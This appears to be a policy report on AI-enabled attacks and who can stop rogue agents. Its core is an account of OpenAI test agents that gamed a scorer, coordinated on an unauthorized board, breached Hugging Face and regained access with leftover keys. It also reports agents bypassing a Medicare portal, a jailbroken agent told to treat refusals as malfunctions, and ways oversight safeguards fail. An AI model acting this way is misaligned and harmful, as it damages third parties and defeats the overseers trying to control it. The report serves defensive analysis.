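*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from researchers at AISI and Oxford, reports that AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations matter because people may tell a researcher they agree with something and then do nothing about it. But the study doesn't show whether AI would be as effective at persuading a nurse to give up her password,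 or how well people could resist if they had their own AI checking what they read.

Attackers don't need a huge model to persuade or deceive people. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) cites an experiment in which freely available models, roughly small enough to run on a home computer, were more politically persuasive than a human control group. It also cites studies in which people recognized fake images and voices only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Puri estimates that ten old data-center chips, available secondhand for thousands of dollars, would provide enough computing for all the campaigns he considered, such as disinformation botnets and voice-cloning fraud. His estimates assume that models of this size are good enough for these tasks, which he concedes nobody has fully proved.

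Evaluations of Community Notes, the d/acc favorite in this domain, find that notes work but often appear too late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) found that reposts fell by nearly half after a note appeared, but by only a little over a tenth over the whole life of a post, because most of the spread had already happened. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2024) found no clear overall effect and suggested that notes came too late.

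Neither study involved an opponent trying to defeat the notes. The algorithm relies on agreement between people of opposing politics, so an attacker could try to fake that agreement by running convincing accounts on both sides. An agent could also avoid notes by using email or private chat, where nobody else sees the message to add one.

### Physical infrastructure: little direct evidence

Direct evidence about physical resilience to AI attack is thin, partly because no one would deliberately black out a city to test it. The closest substitute is Cooling Tower, an AISI cyber range built around industrial control systems. In April 2026, Mythos Preview got stuck on the range's office computers and never reached the industrial part. By May, a newer version had completed the range in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower has no active defenders, and it doesn't test whether the people who depend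 on the simulated controls could manage without them.

The 2021 criminal attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the eastern United States, shows that this second question matters. The company shut the pipeline, and drivers across the South began panic buying. Murphy and Stone note that the group allegedly responsible said it hadn't meant to cause shortages. Better computer security would have helped Colonial, but larger fuel reserves would also have helped, whatever had closed the pipeline.

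Home solar power and local food stores have the same advantage. A hacker can't shut down a village's solar panels by attacking the national grid, unless the panels are controlled over the internet. But the evidence that such measures work comes mostly from storms and wars, and an attacker, unlike a storm, can target the villages that have no panels.

### The months before everyone has it

Hardening may not immediately have to withstand attacks that use the best models, since few people can use them at first. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on their own computers, whereas anyone can run an open-weight model privately and remove its safeguards. Defenders can therefore use the time before open-weight models catch up to prepare.

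AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model at the time, matched closed models that were four months older on short tasks and seven months older on cyber ranges. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and a newer model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared overall abilities instead of cyber skills and placed GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from about six months earlier.

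Individual results vary around the averages. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, only three months after a model first did so. It was well behind on harder work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the strongest models could turn an average of 20 of 41 known browser flaws into full control of the target program, while Kimi K3 could not do this with any of them. Price can matter as much as skill. In tests by the company Vals that Mediafax reported, the open-weight model DeepSeek achieved 73% of the objectives at $2 or $3 an attempt, and OpenAI's restricted model achieved 81% at $17 to $46 an attempt.

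In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Like Bernardi and colleagues, she argues that falling costs make it impractical to control a capability forever. She wants governments to assume that it will spread and use the buffer to prepare.

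The buffer is worth only what defenders do with it, and much of what they need to do takes longer.

| What had to happen | How long it took |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models matching closed ones on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Equifax shutting down its vulnerable application after the flaw became public | Nearly 5 months |
| Equifax carrying out its security modernization plan | Unfinished after 2 years |
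| A Covid vaccine, from genome to first authorization after large trials | About 11 months |

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model could match it between January and April 2027. That would be enough time for a well-run company to patch everything it has, but not for a company like Equifax to rebuild its systems. AISI cautions that the gap it measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps, so the actual gap could be longer.

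New AI capabilities keep appearing at the frontier and spreading a few months later, so an organization that takes two years to modernize will always be preparing for models that are already out of date. Hardening keeps up only if organizations respond to each new capability before it spreads.

Who benefits depends on who has early access. The 13 American firms with Mythos Preview could start searching for flaws at once, while a hospital had to wait for them to publish fixes. The buffer also assumes that the developer controls the model in the meantime. That assumption is reasonable for a criminal who has to wait until the model can be downloaded, but much less so for a rogue agent, which may come from the most advanced model before anyone else has it.

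### Would defenses advance too?

Buterin's strongest defense of hardening is *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. In its worse ending, the AI quietly infects most people with engineered pathogens in 2030, then triggers the pathogens with a chemical spray and kills nearly everyone.

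Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker miraculous technology and leaves everybody else with roughly today's defenses. In the same scenario, AI has already transformed medicine and industry, and he argues that a civilization capable of that could also put air filters and germ-killing lamps in its buildings and continuously test for infections. He also argues that AI can help programmers remove software flaws until few remain, and that personal AIs could warn people about manipulation. These defenses require defenders to have AI not too far behind the best, so he is wary of plans in which one country or company races ahead to keep everyone safe.

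The laboratory results support part of Buterin's argument. AI did help large firms find more flaws, and attackers do run out of easy ones if defenders fix nearly all of them. But the Equifax record and the UK survey show what defenders actually install, whereas his argument is about what they could install. Fitting filters in millions of buildings requires money and workers, and somebody has to order it before the danger is obvious. A superintelligent AI controlling robots might do the work quickly, but in *AI 2027* that AI is planning the attack.

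Vermeer and Heitzenrater defend hardening on different grounds. They think existing kinds of safeguard could stop even a superintelligent agent. These include encryption, limits on how much data can leave a system, and air gaps, which keep a computer off every outside network. They also suggest requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. If an AI has an independent 10% chance of persuading each of three people, it has a 0.1% chance of persuading them all.

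The three may not fail independently. If there is even a 5% chance that the AI finds a trick that works on all three, such as a forged order from their boss, its overall chance of success is about 5%, fifty times higher than if they were independent. Human attackers have also gotten past air gaps. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges in a plant that was not connected to the internet, probably by traveling on a USB drive. A safeguard that people have beaten is unlikely to stop something smarter, although it may slow it down.

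Hardening is difficult but still useful. It has to work much better in the takeover scenario than in the hospital case, because a hospital can survive a few stolen passwords.

Buterin's personal AI bodyguards would do some interdiction if they protected a hospital, because a defensive AI that watches a network day and night would also be well suited to disconnecting intruders. Zero Energy had no such defender, so the failure of its hardening doesn't show how well a watched network would perform against the same models.

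## Who found and stopped unauthorized AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and used an AI to monitor its network, found intruders in its systems and removed them. They were AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI didn't realize its agents were responsible until July 20, a week after the break-in ended.

Both companies have published accounts of the incident, and outside researchers reviewed part of it, so it is the best case from 2026 for learning who can stop an agent and with what authority.

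### What Hugging Face could do alone

Hugging Face, the victim, described the attack in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to separate real warnings from noise, flagged the attack. Staff closed the flaws the intruders had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

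Hugging Face's alarm system correctly connected the signals but failed to mark the result as serious, so it never alerted the staff on call, according to *The agent was cheating on a test*, a blog post by the security vendor Anzenna. The agents did most of their work over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed the system so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

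Staff then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, running on its own computers. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

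Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own network, but it couldn't shut them down because it didn't know who was running them or which model they used. The agents had also stored their tools and the data they stole on other companies' services, which Hugging Face didn't control.

### What OpenAI missed, and what it then did

OpenAI had started the agents, with some safeguards off, on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that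 evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

The following timeline comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using a board in late June |
| June 27 | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
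| July 5 | An alert after a crash, then signs that agents had administrator access | Took the affected software offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked known routes; cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face's announcement | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity | Began investigating, and soon stopped the active tests |
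| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face, blocked the test and cut outside access |
| July 23 | Other work still using the same family of models | Reported all of it shut down and locked up the weights |
| July 29 | One more version of the model still in use | Shut it down |

The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came eleven days after they regained internet access on July 8. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasized the earlier signals. The most important was on June 27, two weeks before the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems. Responders already knew then that agents were using internal software as an improvised message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the board's significance even after July 5. In June, therefore, some people at OpenAI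 had the information needed to stop the agents, and others had the power to do so.

Stopping that one test might not have been enough. On July 5 OpenAI went further and took the software offline, but new agents found another way out within three days. On July 19 agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Gruetzemacher's warning about dormant copies applies in a milder form, because the later agents regained access without any copy of the earlier ones surviving.

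The attack on Hugging Face may have ended without anyone deciding to end it. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't know why. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, an IT firm's summary, the agents had not discussed a shared deadline, so the investigators think an external process terminated them. OpenAI hadn't yet linked its agents to the attack, so July 12 shouldn't count as a successful interdiction.

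OpenAI acted quickly once it understood the problem. In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six groups of software containers the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. But it took OpenAI until July 29, ten days after the alert, to shut down the last version of the model, even though the software and the computers were its own.

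### How the two companies found the link

OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned through this request that it was responsible. Hugging Face then confirmed that it had found one of OpenAI's server names, and an outside account that the agents had used, in its own investigation.

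Neither company could have made the link so quickly alone. Hugging Face had traces of an attack but didn't know who was responsible, and OpenAI didn't know whom its misbehaving agents had attacked. Both shared what they had without a government forcing them to.

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI limited the outside researchers to events up to July 13, so nobody independent has checked what happened on July 19 or how well OpenAI responded. The researchers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the enormous logs, and warned that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

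### Other escapes from tests

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, some as far back as April, Anadolu Agency reported. In Australia, an OpenAI agent bypassed the controls on the Medicare statistics portal in June and reached non-public files. Nobody found patient records among them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). The public learned of the incident in September. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) also lists agents that reached a research organization's private data and altered another organization's database.

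Quiet cases like the Australian one are harder for a victim to handle than the attack on Hugging Face. An agent that reads a few files on a public website may look like any other visitor, and the developer's logs hold the best record of what it did. The portal's owner can fix the flaw and block an address, but may need the developer to tell it that an AI agent was involved.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. METR's review had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Better records would help investigators trace agents but wouldn't make anyone stop a test, which is the decision that went wrong on June 27.

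Slow reporting matters because agents work quickly. In October, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described agents that reportedly got into the company's business systems through third-party software in less than half a day. Even if Anthropic had approved that attempt, a response that began eleven days later would be far too late to stop such agents.

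### Agents that somebody launched on purpose

In several of the attacks reported from September onward, people used agents deliberately, and no AI developer was running the agent in its own test environment.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an agent that spent more than two weeks attacking a telecom company and 13 organizations that used its data center and cloud services. Its operator occasionally sent messages such as "Go on" and "Stop." When security software blocked one of its tools, the agent wrote a replacement. The security firm Malbear Labs regularly searches for folders left open to the internet and discovered the campaign by finding the agent's working folder, so a more careful operator might have gone unnoticed.

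The claim that the agent reached millions of patient records comes from its own reports. It ran on a DeepSeek model with instructions to treat any refusal as a malfunction. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so if the operator was running his own copy, the company could not switch it off. Only the operator and whoever owned the machines he used could do that.

In November Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out what was probably the first fully automated cyberattack, against French media, entertainment and education websites, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian report relaying Politico. Whether it was the first depends on the definition, because OpenAI's agents also worked without human direction in July, although the hackers, unlike OpenAI, meant to attack their victims.

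Governments mostly responded to such attacks with warnings and investigations. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an agent allegedly logged in, found a flaw and accessed personal data. Data protection agencies can penalize organizations that fail to protect data, but finding the attacker isn't their job.

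On November 13 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that uses language models to automate attacks. In some incidents, its users had gone from picking a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Eleven days later, a breach of an unclassified system that CIA analysts used became public (IBTimes UK, *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About*, 2026). Reports tie the breach to ARTEX, but nobody has publicly identified the attackers, and the break-in may have come before the warning. The warning could help organizations harden their systems, but it couldn't remove ARTEX because anyone can copy it.

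### Which steps had no owner

The three schemes cover the steps of the Hugging Face response unevenly. The table applies the schemes' definitions, treating the break-in as the initial harm.

| Step | Who took it in July | Adaptation framework | d/acc | US homeland security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and evict the intruders | Hugging Face | Remedy | Cyber | Protection |
| Trace the agents to their source | Both companies | Information gathering, outside the three categories | None | None |
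| End the agents' runs | OpenAI | Development intervention | Cyber, because OpenAI was searching its own machines | Protection |
| Clean up the outside account | OpenAI | Remedy | None | Protection |

The adaptation framework is weak on ending the agents' runs. In Bernardi and colleagues' chain, diffusion comes before use, but the model behind most of the attack never left OpenAI. Switching it off therefore counts as a development intervention, not as adaptation. If a developer doesn't notice its agents or won't stop them, the framework doesn't make anyone else responsible for stopping them.

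Under d/acc, nobody would have traced the agents, because it covers what each company does on its own computers but not the exchange of information between companies. Buterin's liability proposal would at least give OpenAI a reason to communicate with the other companies, and it would be easy to apply here because OpenAI was the developer, operator and user.

The American doctrine has the same gap for a different reason, since it reserves attribution for terrorism, which nobody suspected here.

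These cases provide little evidence about how to stop an agent that has copied itself to rented or stolen machines and pays its own expenses. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents ran on their developers' systems, so the developers could switch them off. The telecom agent is a closer match because no AI company was in charge of it, but it still had an operator who could tell it to stop.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency

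RAND explored the harder situation in a war game called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. The 50 players acted as the president's most senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

Each game lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first turn, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn is set a week later, when the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories.

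The players' plans depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue agent, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. Mobilizing against China would wreck the cooperation they would need in the other two cases. They agreed that some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers the attackers might have taken over and better defending critical infrastructure.

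The players in every game wanted to counterattack the rogue agent, but they weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer, one of the exercise's organizers, considers extremely unlikely to work on a global scale. They thought the government was poor at shutting down machines selectively and would need help from the companies that make and run them. It would also depend on the owners of affected networks to learn what the agents were doing.

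Some of them wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, much as civil defense volunteers once helped in wartime. Others worried that vigilantes would smash equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

The game can show what officials would want but not whether it would work, since RAND wrote the scenario and decided how the agents behaved. RAND also gave the players the correct attribution after a week. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face needed nine days from the first break-in to establish attribution, although the company responsible had the agents' logs and cooperated fully. An agent with no owner could take much longer to identify. Governments elsewhere have also begun to practice, and *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands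 and France.

### What a state takedown looks like

States have more experience stopping software that criminals control. In August 2023 the US Department of Justice announced an operation against Qakbot, a network of more than 700,000 infected computers. Criminals had built it largely through spam emails, and other gangs used it to launch ransomware attacks. Agencies from the United States and six European countries took part.

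With a court's authorization, the FBI took over the network's control system and redirected its traffic to the FBI's own servers. It used these servers to make the infected computers download a small program that removed Qakbot. The Justice Department said the operation affected only what the criminals had installed, not the owners' files. Investigators also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

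Two legal rules make this possible. US law generally forbids accessing a computer without authorization but exempts lawfully authorized police work. Since 2016, a single federal judge has also been able to approve remote searches of infected machines in many parts of the country in some investigations of computer damage.

In 2025 prosecutors charged Qakbot's alleged leader, a Russian, and said he had kept attacking companies by other methods after the takedown. An AI agent might be harder to remove than Qakbot. The FBI could take over Qakbot's control system, but copies of an agent that each make their own decisions might not have one. Even so, the case shows that a state can lawfully remove software from hundreds of thousands of strangers' computers without obvious harm.

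### Who should have the power to stop an agent

The case for giving the power to states starts with the law. A company can switch off anything on its own computers, and a hosting company can usually close the account of a customer who breaks its terms. But when a computer belongs to someone else who won't cooperate, generally only a state can authorize entering or seizing it. OpenAI and Hugging Face never needed a court because OpenAI owned the machines and wanted to stop the agents. If OpenAI had refused, Hugging Face could have improved its defenses, sued or gone to the police, but it couldn't lawfully have broken into OpenAI's computers to stop the agents.

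Buterin's warning that the central authority is often the source of the danger fits the July attack fairly well. The attackers were agents from OpenAI, which had some of the world's most capable models and full control of the machines they ran on. Hugging Face, which lacked that control, was the first to notice the attack and to tell the public. The big providers' central safety filters hindered Hugging Face when it tried to investigate with AI, so it used an open-weight model that nobody could block.

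Supporters of state power can answer that OpenAI is judging its own case, which courts exist to prevent. An outside authority that had seen the June 27 alert might have ordered a stop that OpenAI's staff thought unnecessary. The Qakbot operation also suggests that judges can keep such power narrow. Attackers can also use the open models and tools that help defenders, as the telecom agent and ARTEX show, so spreading AI widely doesn't remove the need for someone to go after the people who misuse it.

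Someone who shares Buterin's worry could reply that an authority able to act on June 27 would need to see in real time what every AI company was running. A government could use that access to watch its opponents or steal from rivals, and might exempt its own military, as Buterin expects. A court might not have been faster either, because the agents did most of the damage over a weekend and investigators would have had to know whose computers to name in a warrant.

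This reply is a strong argument against constant surveillance, but a much weaker one against narrow court orders. Qakbot's investigators needed to see only one criminal network, not everybody's computers. If an agent has spread to stolen machines, the alternative to such an order is to ask each owner to find and delete it, and many won't know they have it. Buterin's own hardware pause also allows some central power in an emergency.

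The power to shut down machines could also be stolen. Some of the RAND players suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, and worries about security and civil rights came up in two of the games. According to noze, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on July 19, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. A remote switch that lets a government turn off any dangerous machine would be an attractive target for agents like these, which could use it to turn off the defenders' machines.
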